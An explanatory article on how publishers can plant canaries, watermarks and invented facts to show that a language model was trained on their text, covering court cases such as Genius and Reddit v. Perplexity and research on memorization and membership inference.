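The United States has no database right, so an American company whose facts or licensed texts have been copied may turn to state law, such as contract or unfair competition law. Federal law preempts a state claim that enforces a right equivalent to copyright, unless the claim includes an extra element that makes it different in kind. Nester's state claims survived preemption because Nester alleged that Hagstrom had misled customers as well as copied the guide.

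Genius, the lyrics website that had hidden "Red Handed" in its apostrophes, lost its case against Google and LyricFind, a company that supplied lyrics to Google. The watermark was good evidence that lyrics displayed by Google had come from Genius's transcriptions, perhaps through LyricFind. But songwriters and music publishers owned the lyrics, and Genius only had a licence to show them. It therefore sued under state law, relying largely on its terms of service, which barred visitors from copying the transcriptions for commercial use.

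A federal judge dismissed Genius's case in 2020, holding that its claims were an attempt to control the copying of lyrics, which is a matter for copyright law. The appeals court in New York agreed in March 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, judges assume the claimant's factual allegations are true. No court therefore had to decide whether the watermark proved copying, and even an admission of copying would not have changed the outcome.

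### Reddit's test post

Reddit has done better by suing over how a company got access to its posts. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, and three companies that sell tools or networks for scraping, the automatic collection of web pages. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), the scraping companies could not easily collect posts from Reddit's own site, so they took excerpts from Google's search results. According to figures Reddit subpoenaed from Google, they collected about 3.1 billion results pages with Reddit content in thirteen days of July 2025.

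To connect Perplexity to this, Reddit wrote a test post that, it says, only Google's search engine could crawl and that appeared nowhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's service was returning the post's contents in response to queries. Reddit likened the post to a marked banknote and concluded that Perplexity or the scraping companies must have taken the text from Google's results.

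The speed makes retrieval by far the most likely explanation. Reddit itself describes a system in which Perplexity stores web content in a database and another company's language model uses it to write answers. The test post is also consistent with Perplexity's statement, reported in PPC Land's *perplexity denies training ai models as cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*, that it "does not train AI models on content".

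If Reddit's description of the post is accurate, the test is also strong evidence that the text passed through Google. It is weaker evidence of who collected it, which could have been any of the three scraping companies, Perplexity itself, or a supplier that Reddit did not sue. Google could have distinguished them only by showing slightly different wording to each network of scrapers, much as the owner of a mailing list can spell a name differently for each customer. Reddit also describes no control, such as a similar post hidden from Google as well. If Perplexity had reproduced that post too, the leak would have been somewhere other than Google.

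Reddit's main claims rest on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. The technology here is SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated visitors out of its search results. Perplexity (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had not scraped anything, that SearchGuard belonged to Google, and that anyone could read the same results freely. It also pointed out that Reddit's users own most of the posts, and cited the *Genius* decision. Reddit replied in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) that the Act lets "any person injured" by circumvention sue, whether or not that person owns the copyright.

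The court largely sided with Reddit in a decision that internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* dates to 31 July 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's fuller account, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, the court compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house only to residents, and held that SearchGuard could control access even though human visitors can read the results. The court found that Reddit had plausibly alleged that SerpApi, one of the scraping companies, circumvented SearchGuard, and that Perplexity did so itself because it used SerpApi's tool to set the terms of the searches and run them.

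Neither account of the ruling mentions the test post. According to Loeb & Loeb, the claim against Perplexity survived because of what Reddit alleged about Perplexity's use of SerpApi's tool. The post can show only that text from Google's results reached Perplexity, which would support Reddit's story without establishing that Perplexity circumvented anything. The court also did not find that the test had worked, since it was deciding whether Reddit's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. The post may matter more if Perplexity later disputes where its data came from.

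The court dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment as preempted, the same ground on which Genius's claims failed. It also dismissed a claim against SerpApi under a separate provision on technology that prevents copying, because SearchGuard controls who can access the text but has no effect on what they do with it afterwards.

Other judges may see access controls differently. A few days before the ruling in Reddit's case, Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, reported that a judge had dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, though Google could refile it. Loeb & Loeb say that the court in Reddit's case distinguished the two suits because Reddit had described the terms of its licensing agreements and Google had not.

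Reddit's exclusive arrangement with Google has since been challenged in antitrust counterclaims. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, reported in September on claims that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two other search engines lost access to Reddit in July 2024, six months before SearchGuard was introduced. The exclusivity also helped make the test post informative, because if several search engines had been able to crawl the post, its appearance on Perplexity would not have pointed to Google.

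### Traps in a suit over AI training

In a lawsuit over AI training, a planted entry would be most useful at the start. A publisher usually can't see what a developer trained on, and a court will dismiss a complaint based only on suspicion. If a model reproduces an entry that appears in only one book, the publisher has a specific reason to allege that the developer used that book. If the case reaches discovery, the publisher can ask to inspect the training data, and a record of the book's file there would be better proof than anything the model writes.

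A trap might also identify which copy the developer used. A publisher could put one marker in the edition it sells and another in its review copies, and the marker that a model repeats would suggest where the text came from. That could matter if the publisher claims, as Reddit does, that somebody bypassed an access control to obtain the text.

A match would not prove who made the copy. The developer may have bought a dataset from a company that collected the book, or trained on a web page that quoted the planted entry.

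Even a perfect match might involve nothing that copyright protects. Suppose the invented page about Lake Veskarrow presents the lake as real, and a model repeats that it is 173 metres deep. Under *Nester's* and *Alexandria*, an American court would probably treat the depth as a fact and the lake's name as unprotected. Admitting on the page that the lake is fictional would hardly help, because a name and a number are too slight to be protected on their own. Copyright can protect the page's sentences, however. If the developer copied the whole page into its training data, the publisher would sue over those sentences and use the depth only as evidence.

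The same distinction arose when authors sued OpenAI in a New York federal court. According to Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*, Judge Stein let the suit continue because the authors had made a case for actual copying and because a jury could find ChatGPT's outputs, including two based on George R. R. Martin's work, substantially similar to their books. A planted entry could have helped the authors show actual copying, but to show similarity they had to compare ChatGPT's outputs with Martin's writing.

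A developer that admits copying protected text could still win on fair use, a defence that Hagstrom also raised against Nester. American courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. A trap has some bearing on the amount taken if it shows that a whole book was in the training data. It has almost no bearing on whether training serves a sufficiently different purpose from the book, or whether the model's answers will reduce the author's sales.

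## Testing whether a model was trained on a planted text

Before a court weighs fair use, a publisher needs evidence that a developer trained a model on its text. Researchers look for that evidence in the probabilities the model assigns to texts. Because models also assign high probabilities to ordinary sentences that were not in their training data, researchers have to compare the planted text with similar texts that nobody planted.

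The method comes from research on privacy. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model trained on private messages might retain a rare secret from them. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on the result. When they typed the sentence up to "078-", the model supplied the remaining digits. It had retained the social security number even though its roughly 600,000 weights were too few to store the whole collection and the number did not help it predict financial news.

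To measure memorization, researchers completed the sentence "The random number is" with nine randomly drawn digits, 281265017. They inserted this sentence, which they called a canary, into the training data and trained the model as usual. They then ranked all billion possible nine-digit endings by the probability the trained model gave each one. The planted number ranked first. The runner-up, 281265117, differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

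A canary's place in this list is its rank, which Carlini and colleagues convert into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

With a billion possible canaries, the first term is about 29.9. A canary ranked first has the maximum exposure, 29.9 − 0 = 29.9. One ranked 1,000th has an exposure of 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9, and one halfway down the list has an exposure of 1, the median for a model not trained on the canary. Each extra unit of exposure halves the share of candidates that rank at least as high.

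Exposure can reveal memorization that ordinary use of a model would not. The canary's number began with 2, but the model's most probable next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who let the model finish the sentence would not have obtained the number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure for this reason to study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Ranking a planted code against other codes can reveal a slight effect of training even when the model never writes the code out.

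When there are too many candidates to score, a random sample will often do. If 5 of 5,000 sampled alternatives score at least as well as the canary, the estimated share is 1 in 1,000 and the exposure is about 10. If none do, the sample gives only a rough lower limit on the exposure. In that case, Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and extrapolated, but the resulting estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

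They also tested Smart Compose, a Google tool that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on emails from millions of users. They inserted each canary between 1 and 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10, far too low for anyone to recover the text. By contrast, a translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorized a canary after four insertions.

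### Why the draw has to be random

Carlini and colleagues wanted to help developers check their own models. A publisher can use the same ranking to accuse a developer, provided it can state the test's false positive rate.

Suppose the publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to put on its website and keeps the other 999 private. After the developer releases a model, the publisher uses it to score all 1,000 strings. If the model was not trained on the planted string, that string is equally likely to take any rank. The p-value is the probability that it would then rank at least as high as it did, which is 1 in 1,000 for first place and 10 in 1,000, or 1%, for tenth.

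Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, prove the general rule with the same reasoning that limited lucky guesses at Lake Veskarrow's randomly drawn depth. At most k of the N strings can rank in the first k places, so a string drawn without regard to the model has at most a k/N chance of ranking there. The publisher can therefore limit the false positive rate without knowing how the developer trained the model. When the test ranks every possible canary, the p-value is 2 to the power of minus the exposure, so an exposure of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 1,000.

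The proof fails if the publisher chooses the string for its looks instead of at random, because a pronounceable string might outrank 999 jumbled ones even in a model that was never trained on it. The proof also fails if the publisher can decide afterwards which string to call the planted one, so it would be sensible to deposit the full list and the result of the draw with a third party before publishing anything.

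If the planted string ranks first among 1,000 strings, that is strong evidence that the model was trained on it. If the string would rank first 30% of the time for a model trained on it, and 0.1% of the time for a model that wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.001 = 300. But testing many models raises the risk of a false accusation. With twenty models that weren't trained on the string, the chance that it ranks first for at least one of them can be as high as 2%.

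### The dispute over membership inference

Most texts contain no canary, so researchers have tried ordinary membership inference on them. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) described the basic problem of deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data when one can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs. Their test relied on differences between a model's predictions for records it was trained on and for other records. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where the mere fact that a patient is included is sensitive.

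Unlike researchers who train their own model, an outsider studying a commercial one does not know which records were used and cannot retrain it without a given record. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes membership inference unsuitable for proving that a developer used a text. The accuser has to show that the model's behaviour would be unusual if it had not been trained on the text, but has no model trained without the text to compare it with.

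A common substitute is to compare the suspect text with texts published after training ended. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick a real book passage from a set that also contained three paraphrases of it. They tried all 24 orders of the options, because models tend to favour certain positions, and used books published from 2023 onwards to measure how well each model did on unfamiliar text. ChatGPT identified nearly 80% of the passages from *The Hobbit*. On models that return only text, the method classified books with an average accuracy of 72%.

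Newer books differ from older ones in style, subject and the events they mention, so a model may do better on an older book for reasons unrelated to training on it. Comparing texts published just before and just after the training cutoff reduces these differences, but the developer may have collected the relevant website a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the data. Some developers also add newer material after the official cutoff.

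An author could instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts. But finished work usually differs in quality from a draft, and Zhang and colleagues raise a deeper problem. In their hypothetical example, J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps encyclopedia articles and reviews about them. The model will still give a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, so the test will wrongly indicate that it was trained on the books.

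Experiments by Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already pointed to a similar weakness. The tests often flagged records that merely resembled ones in the training data. The paper describes an auditor presenting such a test to a judge or jury, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often it flags similar records that were never used.

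A positive result can still be correct. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference as a way to evaluate privacy protections when researchers control the training. For a commercial model, however, the test's false positive rate is unknown, so nobody can calculate how much a positive result should change the odds that the model was trained on the text.

A random canary avoids the problem because the unplanted strings come from the same random draw, so they don't differ from it systematically. It should also be meaningless and hidden, for example in a web page's code, so that nobody quotes or discusses it. A publisher has to plant the canary before the developer collects the text, so it can't help an author whose book is already in a training dataset.

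### Copyright traps in a full training run

A test that limits false accusations can still miss real training. Meeus and colleagues measured detection under fairly realistic conditions, using CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-weight model that a partner team was training from scratch on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and computer code.

The researchers planted traps in 7,500 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. Each book received a different trap of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. Most of the traps were synthetic text generated by Llama 2, and these appeared in their books 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The training run went through the books twice, so the model processed the most frequent traps 2,000 times. For comparison, the researchers generated other sequences in the same way and left them out of the training data.

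They tried three ways of scoring a sequence. The most successful divided the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the tokens high probabilities, by Llama 2's loss on the same sequence. This corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict.

They reported the results as AUC, short for area under the curve. If one picks a planted trap and an unplanted one at random, AUC is the probability that the test gives the planted one the more suspicious score. Guessing produces 0.5 and a perfect test 1. These are the results for the most successful score:

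| Length of trap | Once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The best result required adding enough text to roughly double the length of an average book. The trap was 100 tokens long and was repeated 1,000 times, for a total of 100,000 tokens, while the average book in the collection had about 98,000.

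Two existing methods that look for memorization of the book itself did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. Their inventors had reported AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 on larger models. To test whether training had in effect discarded the synthetic traps as noise, the researchers repeated real 50-token excerpts from the books 100 times. The AUC was 0.492, which suggests that the strangeness of the traps was not the problem.

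Among the longest and most frequent traps, less predictable text was easier to detect. The AUC was roughly 0.65 for the most predictable text and 0.8 for the least predictable. The AUC was still rising when training ended. Storing the model's weights at much lower precision, as people do to run models on small devices, reduced the best AUC only from 0.748 to 0.697.

An AUC of 0.75 is still too low to support an accusation based on one trap. If the scores of planted and unplanted traps follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unplanted traps will catch only about one planted trap in twelve. Under the same assumption, a publisher that averaged the scores of twenty independent traps, one per book, would detect training about 97% of the time at the same false positive rate, as long as all twenty books were in the training data.

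Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment on copyright traps did not use a rank test and so set no limit on false positives. The unplanted sequences came from the same process as the planted ones, so an author could easily fix this by generating 999 more unplanted sequences and ranking the planted trap among them.

Few novelists would let a trap interrupt their book a thousand times. Meeus and colleagues think the method is better suited to online publishers, who can spread a trap across many articles and hide it from readers. The researchers put a trap in an invisible part of a web page, and a standard web scraper retrieved it.

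### Traps that survive deduplication

Developers may remove repeated text before training, which threatens any trap that depends on repetition. They have good reason to, since *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that models trained on deduplicated data produced about a tenth as much memorized text. Many developers remove only whole documents that are nearly identical, which leaves a trap inside a book untouched. Some also remove any stretch of at least 50 tokens that occurs elsewhere.

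In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tried to evade this stricter filter by making every copy of a trap slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each containing ten versions of a 100-token trap. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. When they replaced four tokens in each version except the original, the AUC fell only to 0.87, and with 32 replacements it was still 0.68.

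If the four replaced tokens are chosen at random, a run of more than 50 unchanged tokens may remain, and the filter will remove it. The researchers therefore divided the trap into four quarters of about 25 tokens and changed one token in each. This leaves at most 48 unchanged tokens between neighbouring changes, too few for the filter to remove. Spacing the changes this way had almost no effect on memorization.

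For a later and broader study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), the same researchers trained four models from different developers, each with roughly 1 to 3 billion weights, on several canaries. They measured how strongly each model memorized a canary from its near-duplicates, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A near-duplicate with 10% of its tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 exact copies. With half its tokens replaced, it was equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19.

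The effect depends mostly on shared words and much less on meaning. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o were worth only 0.34 of an exact copy, less than versions with random tokens in place of 15 of the 100 originals. A publisher who wants to vary a trap should therefore change only a few scattered tokens. The researchers added the canaries after the models had completed their main training, so the figures may differ for models trained from scratch.

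Near-duplicates are also common in ordinary training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that a sequence occurring about 1,000 times had some 4,000 further versions with no more than 14 edits. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow a template and differ mainly in the name and a few details. A model can therefore predict a passage well because it was trained on many similar ones, which is another reason to prefer random canaries to natural text.

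### Random strings across many documents

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) introduces a test for the owner of a whole collection of documents, such as a news website. The owner generates one random string of characters and adds it to every document, perhaps hidden in the page's code. After a model is released, the owner compares its loss on that string with its loss on many other random strings. The p-value is the share of those other strings with a lower loss.

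The planted string often has a lower loss than every alternative in the sample, which shows that the p-value is small but not how small. Wei and colleagues therefore also report a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the planted string's loss and the average loss on the alternatives. They treat a Z-score of −2 as roughly equal to a p-value of 0.05, and −4 as strong enough for most purposes, including tests of several models.

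They trained small models on collections containing such strings and found that adding the string to more documents strengthened the test, but with little further gain beyond about 200. Making the string longer continued to help, because averaging over more characters makes the losses on unplanted strings vary less. For a given model, a larger training dataset weakened the signal, but much less in a model with 410 million weights than in one with 70 million.

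The second kind of watermark replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. A reader sees the same word, but the model receives an unusual sequence of tokens. Choosing the replacements at random for each word separately worked about as well as using a random string of 20 characters. But the signal weakened when several owners used the method in the same training data, because the model learned many of the alternative spellings. Random strings did not interfere with each other this way.

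Wei and colleagues also tested a much larger model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, using random-looking strings that were already in its training data. The strings were hashes, long codes computed from a file or piece of text, which programmers often post on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random sequences of the same length. Using the lenient threshold of −2, they estimated that detection was reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, had Z-scores below −10 after as few as 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but gave weak signals because most of the repetitions were in a single document.

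Ninety repetitions were enough to detect a hash in BLOOM, while the copyright traps in CroissantLLM were almost undetectable after 100 unless they were long. This is partly because BLOOM has about 135 times as many weights and was trained on much less data. A hash that occurs 90 times in BLOOM's 341 billion tokens comes up about 260 times per trillion tokens, while a trap repeated 100 times and processed twice came up about 67 times per trillion in CroissantLLM's training. The traps were also made of more ordinary text than the hashes. A publisher cannot simply apply either repetition count to a current commercial model, because its size and training data are usually secret.

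### The BIG-bench canary

All of these tests require a model's probabilities for particular tokens, which many commercial services do not provide. The tester does not need them if the model writes out the planted string. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate of such a test as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible outputs. With 1,000 prompts and a random nine-digit number, that is about one in a million. The test is valid only if the prompts do not contain the number and web search is off.

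The best-known example comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models released in 2022. Its files contain a unique hexadecimal string so that developers could find them and remove them from training data, because a model trained on the questions and answers might score well from memory. Other benchmarks adopted or extended the string, and it also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation.

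*reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that can reproduce the code. Since nobody could guess the code, each model's training data must have included a document containing it.

It is less clear which document a model learned the string from. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The string alone is weak evidence for that, because a model could have learned it from blog posts and forum discussions. The evidence about GPT-4 is better. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4-base, a version without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 benchmark tasks.

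Google has confirmed that it looks for the text of benchmark questions and does not filter by the canary string. A commenter on the LessWrong post who has direct knowledge of Gemini argued that this method is stronger because it also catches questions copied without the string. The post's author considers it weaker. Each method catches documents that the other misses, and the commenter would prefer to use both. Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters by canary strings, so how Claude Opus 4.5 learned this string remains unexplained.

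Reproducing ordinary prose is weaker evidence that a model was trained on it than reproducing a random code. The research on near-duplicates suggests that a model may be able to assemble a passage from many similar ones. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* warns against relying only on exact overlaps to decide what was in the training data.

### When the service returns only text

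Most planted strings will leave too weak a trace for a model to write them out. Some newer tests therefore spread the signal over a whole dataset and look for it in everything the model writes. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner rewrites the documents to use slightly more green words where there is a choice. A model trained on the rewritten documents may also use slightly more green words.

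Suppose a tester collects 1,000 words from the model. The expected number of green words by chance is 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the words were independent, the chance of finding 560 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000, but they are not, because writers and models repeat themselves. The tester can avoid assuming independence by also counting the green words under 999 unused keys and ranking the real key's count among them, just as with a planted string. The prompts should not include the rewritten documents, since the model may copy their wording.

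*Leave No TRACE* (2025) used a test of this kind on models from three families that had been fine-tuned on watermarked data. The test scores only the places where several words would be plausible, because a word with no plausible alternative gives no evidence of the watermark. The signal was clear when about half of the fine-tuning data carried the watermark, and it survived further training on large amounts of other text. The test is weaker when a model's answers are short or almost fixed, as in many factual tasks. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) likewise needs no access to a model's internals, and it has a proven limit on false positives. Its watermark remained detectable in four models after fine-tuning, including when the data contained only part of the watermarked set or had been lightly edited.

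These results are promising for someone who suspects a company fine-tuned a model on a proprietary dataset. They are much weaker evidence that the same watermark would work for a website that makes up a tiny share of the trillions of tokens in a model's main training data, where far more unmarked text would dilute it. *LexiMark* (2025), which replaces selected words with rarer synonyms, also improved detection, but the smaller models in its tests were existing ones that were trained further.

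A multiple-choice test could also use random canaries without the model's probabilities. The tester could show the model one planted string and three unplanted ones from the same draw and ask which it recognises. A model not trained on the planted string would pick it a quarter of the time, whatever its biases, and its chance of answering correctly for ten independently drawn strings would be about one in a million. However, a model can give a planted string a slightly higher probability without being able to pick it out when asked.

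Developers can easily filter out random strings once they know what to look for. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) instead proposes planting invented facts in natural-looking prose. A tester can then ask the model ordinary questions to check whether it learned those facts.

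## Testing whether a model learned a planted fact

A model that has learned a planted fact, such as the depth of the fictitious Lake Veskarrow, should be able to answer a question about it whose wording never occurred in its training data. A random string such as 281265017 doesn't allow this test because it can't be paraphrased, so a model that has stored it can only reproduce the digits.

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) distinguishes verbatim from factual memorization. A model has memorized a training text verbatim if it can continue the text word for word when given the start, and it has memorized a fact if it can answer questions about something it encountered only in documents. A tester can use a random string to detect only verbatim memorization, but can use an invented fact, such as the depth of a fictitious lake, to detect either kind. The tester can ask the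 model to complete the planted sentence and also ask how deep the lake is.

An invented fact also spreads more easily than a string, since a journalist can report the lake's depth without copying a sentence. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the fact reached the training data, but a reproduced string is better evidence that the developer collected the publisher's own page. The difference matters in court because copyright may protect the publisher's sentences but probably doesn't protect the depth.

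### A pie from Argentina

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues planted facts about a non-existent dish called Heritage Pie. Their method uses GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to generate a plausible name for something in a category such as food, clothing or buildings, and to list 50 possible values for each of its attributes. The researchers pick one value per attribute at random. For Heritage Pie, these included Argentina as the origin and pheasant, okra and papaya as ingredients. Another model, Llama 3.1, then generates as many different documents about the pie as the experiment needs.

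If a model's probabilities are available, the researchers compare its loss on the planted fact with its loss on 1,000 alternatives, such as a pie that comes from France and contains turkey. They express the difference as a Z-score and treat −1.7 or lower as significant at the 5% level. Since the planted values were drawn at random, a tester could also rank the planted fact's loss among those of the alternatives, as with a random string.

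The first experiments used models with 160 million weights, trained on 100 million tokens. With 256 or more documents about the pie, less than 0.1% of the training data, the result was significant at every document length tested. Giving the pie more attributes strengthened the signal. Identical documents worked better than varied ones, but the gap narrowed as the number of documents grew.

Varied documents survive filters better than identical copies or random strings. In a set of 25 documents about the pie, the longest repeated phrase was "The Heritage Pie is a", so a filter for long repeated passages removed nothing. It removed about half the copies of a 100-token text. Ten-character random strings were too short for it to catch, but they stood out when the researchers compared how often short sequences occurred and how predictable they were. The pie did not stand out on that test. However,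 a developer could search for names that occur on only one website, which might well expose an invented dish.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the fact would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They took OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The Z-score was −5.4, and further training on trivia questions weakened it only to −4.6. The researchers then asked the model about each attribute 100 times, and on average 76.5% of the answers included the planted value. A model that had never encountered the pie would give the planted value, which was drawn from a list of 50, about 2% of the time.

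A tester can therefore detect a planted fact in a model of realistic size without seeing the model's probabilities. However, the conditions favored detection. All 1,000 documents came at the end of the model's main training, where they made up roughly half a percent of the text, and the model then made only one pass through a set of trivia questions, much less further training than a commercial chatbot gets.

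### How models acquire and lose invented facts

Timing matters because models forget. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this forgetting step by step. They wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and added them to OLMo's training data partway through training. Some models received each passage ten times in identical words, 100 training steps apart, while others received a different paraphrase each time.

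The researchers measured the probability that a model gave the correct ending of 1,800 test sentences. Some of these were copied from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some combined information from several sentences. Each encounter with a passage raised the probability of the correct endings, which then fell until the next encounter. The rise was largest for the copied sentences and smallest for those that combined information.

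Forgetting followed a regular curve. Between steps t₁ and t₂ after the last encounter, a model lost a share of its gain given approximately by:

share lost = a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

It therefore lost about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 500 and 1,000. The constant a is larger when forgetting is faster. In a model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, the constant for exact sentences was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Identical copies produced larger gains at first, but the two groups were at a similar level by the end of the experiment. Paraphrases did not always slow forgetting. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens forgot the combined facts slightly faster after paraphrases than after identical copies.

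Chang and colleagues infer from these curves that a model will never learn a fact if the gaps between encounters are long enough for each gain to disappear. This would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects, and it would mean that planting a fact on a single page probably won't work. Their inference remains a hypothesis, because they measured probabilities and did not check when a model would start giving the fact as an answer.

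Experiments that control all of a model's training also show that timing matters. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open models on ordinary web text into which they had inserted book passages, test questions and biographies of made-up people. They inserted each text a randomly chosen number of times, from zero to 256. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, the model memorized more than one that had received them throughout. OLMo may therefore have remembered Heritage Pie well partly because the planted text came late in its training.

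In other respects, the *Hubble* results are encouraging for publishers. In a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the model to supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the other details. Relative to the amount of training data, that is 16,000 times rarer than 256 documents in 100 million tokens, so experiments on very small models may greatly exaggerate how many pages a publisher would have to plant. Dilution still matters, since memorization was weaker in a model trained on 500 billion tokens.

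### Completing the sentence but failing the question

The *Hubble* model did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. It had stored the details but often needed the surrounding text to produce them.

In an extreme example from *Writability and the Pathway* (2026), Gao, Tian and colleagues attached extra memory to GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and trained it on 50 invented sentences such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". The model completed all 50 sentences under each of four versions of the training. When asked for the same facts in ordinary questions, it gave responses containing the expected answer only 5% to 29% of the time, depending on the version. Even 29% may overstate what it learned, because the 50 facts had only 25 different answers, so the model could produce a common one without connecting it to the right subject. GPT-2 is also poor at answering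 questions in general, which probably accounts for some of the failures.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) reports a milder form of the same problem in a model with 32 billion weights. As the number of injected facts grew, the model began to fail on paraphrased questions before it failed on direct ones. It answered incorrectly about 90% of the time on entities it had never been taught, the error rate expected from guessing among ten options.

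The form of the training text seems to make a large difference. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models either on structured lists of facts about invented events or on documents based on those lists, such as news articles and blog posts. The models memorized the lists almost perfectly, but training on the lists improved their answers to questions the least. Similarly, the larger *Hubble* model answered name-only prompts better after training on many paraphrases of a biography than after training on the same number of identical copies. A publisher who plans to test a chatbot by asking it questions should therefore describe the lake in many different ways, although exact repetition may give a stronger signal in a test based on probabilities.

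The direction of the question matters too. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier findings that training a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". A model that knows who discovered Lake Veskarrow may be unable to say what Ilse Tarnholt discovered. The same work found that models learn to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, so an open question and a multiple-choice one may give different results. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that a model can memorize one detail of a biography and miss another, so it helps to ask about every marker.

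### Right answers about events the model never met

A model can also do well on questions about invented facts it has never encountered. Kirchenbauer and colleagues held back all documents describing a third of their invented events and trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose almost as much for the held-back events as for those in the training data. Training on ordinary web text alone produced no such improvement.

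The model had no documents about the held-back events, but it may have learned what sort of answer GPT-4o, which wrote the whole dataset, tends to make up. The researchers also suspect that their invented events resembled each other more than they intended. Either way, a tester who compared results only on the planted events before and after training would have credited the whole improvement to learning the planted facts.

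Asking about unplanted events from the same source reveals this problem. Choosing the answers at random, as with the depth of Lake Veskarrow, largely prevents it.

### Two tests for the same lake

Suppose the page about Lake Veskarrow includes the sentence "Surveyors who sounded the lake from a rowing boat put its depth at 173 metres", and the researcher chose the depth at random. With web search off, a tester gives the model the lake's name and the sentence, cut off just before the number. In a separate session, the tester asks how deep Lake Veskarrow is.

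If the model gives 173 both times, it has learned the fact in a form it can use, and its training data very probably included the page or something derived from it. If it completes the sentence but fails the question, that is also good evidence that it was trained on the page, since the number would be just as hard to guess. This result suggests that the model memorized a sentence without learning much about the lake, as might happen if the same paragraph appeared on every page of a website. Or the model may have learned the depth but also learned, later in training, to decline questions about obscure places.

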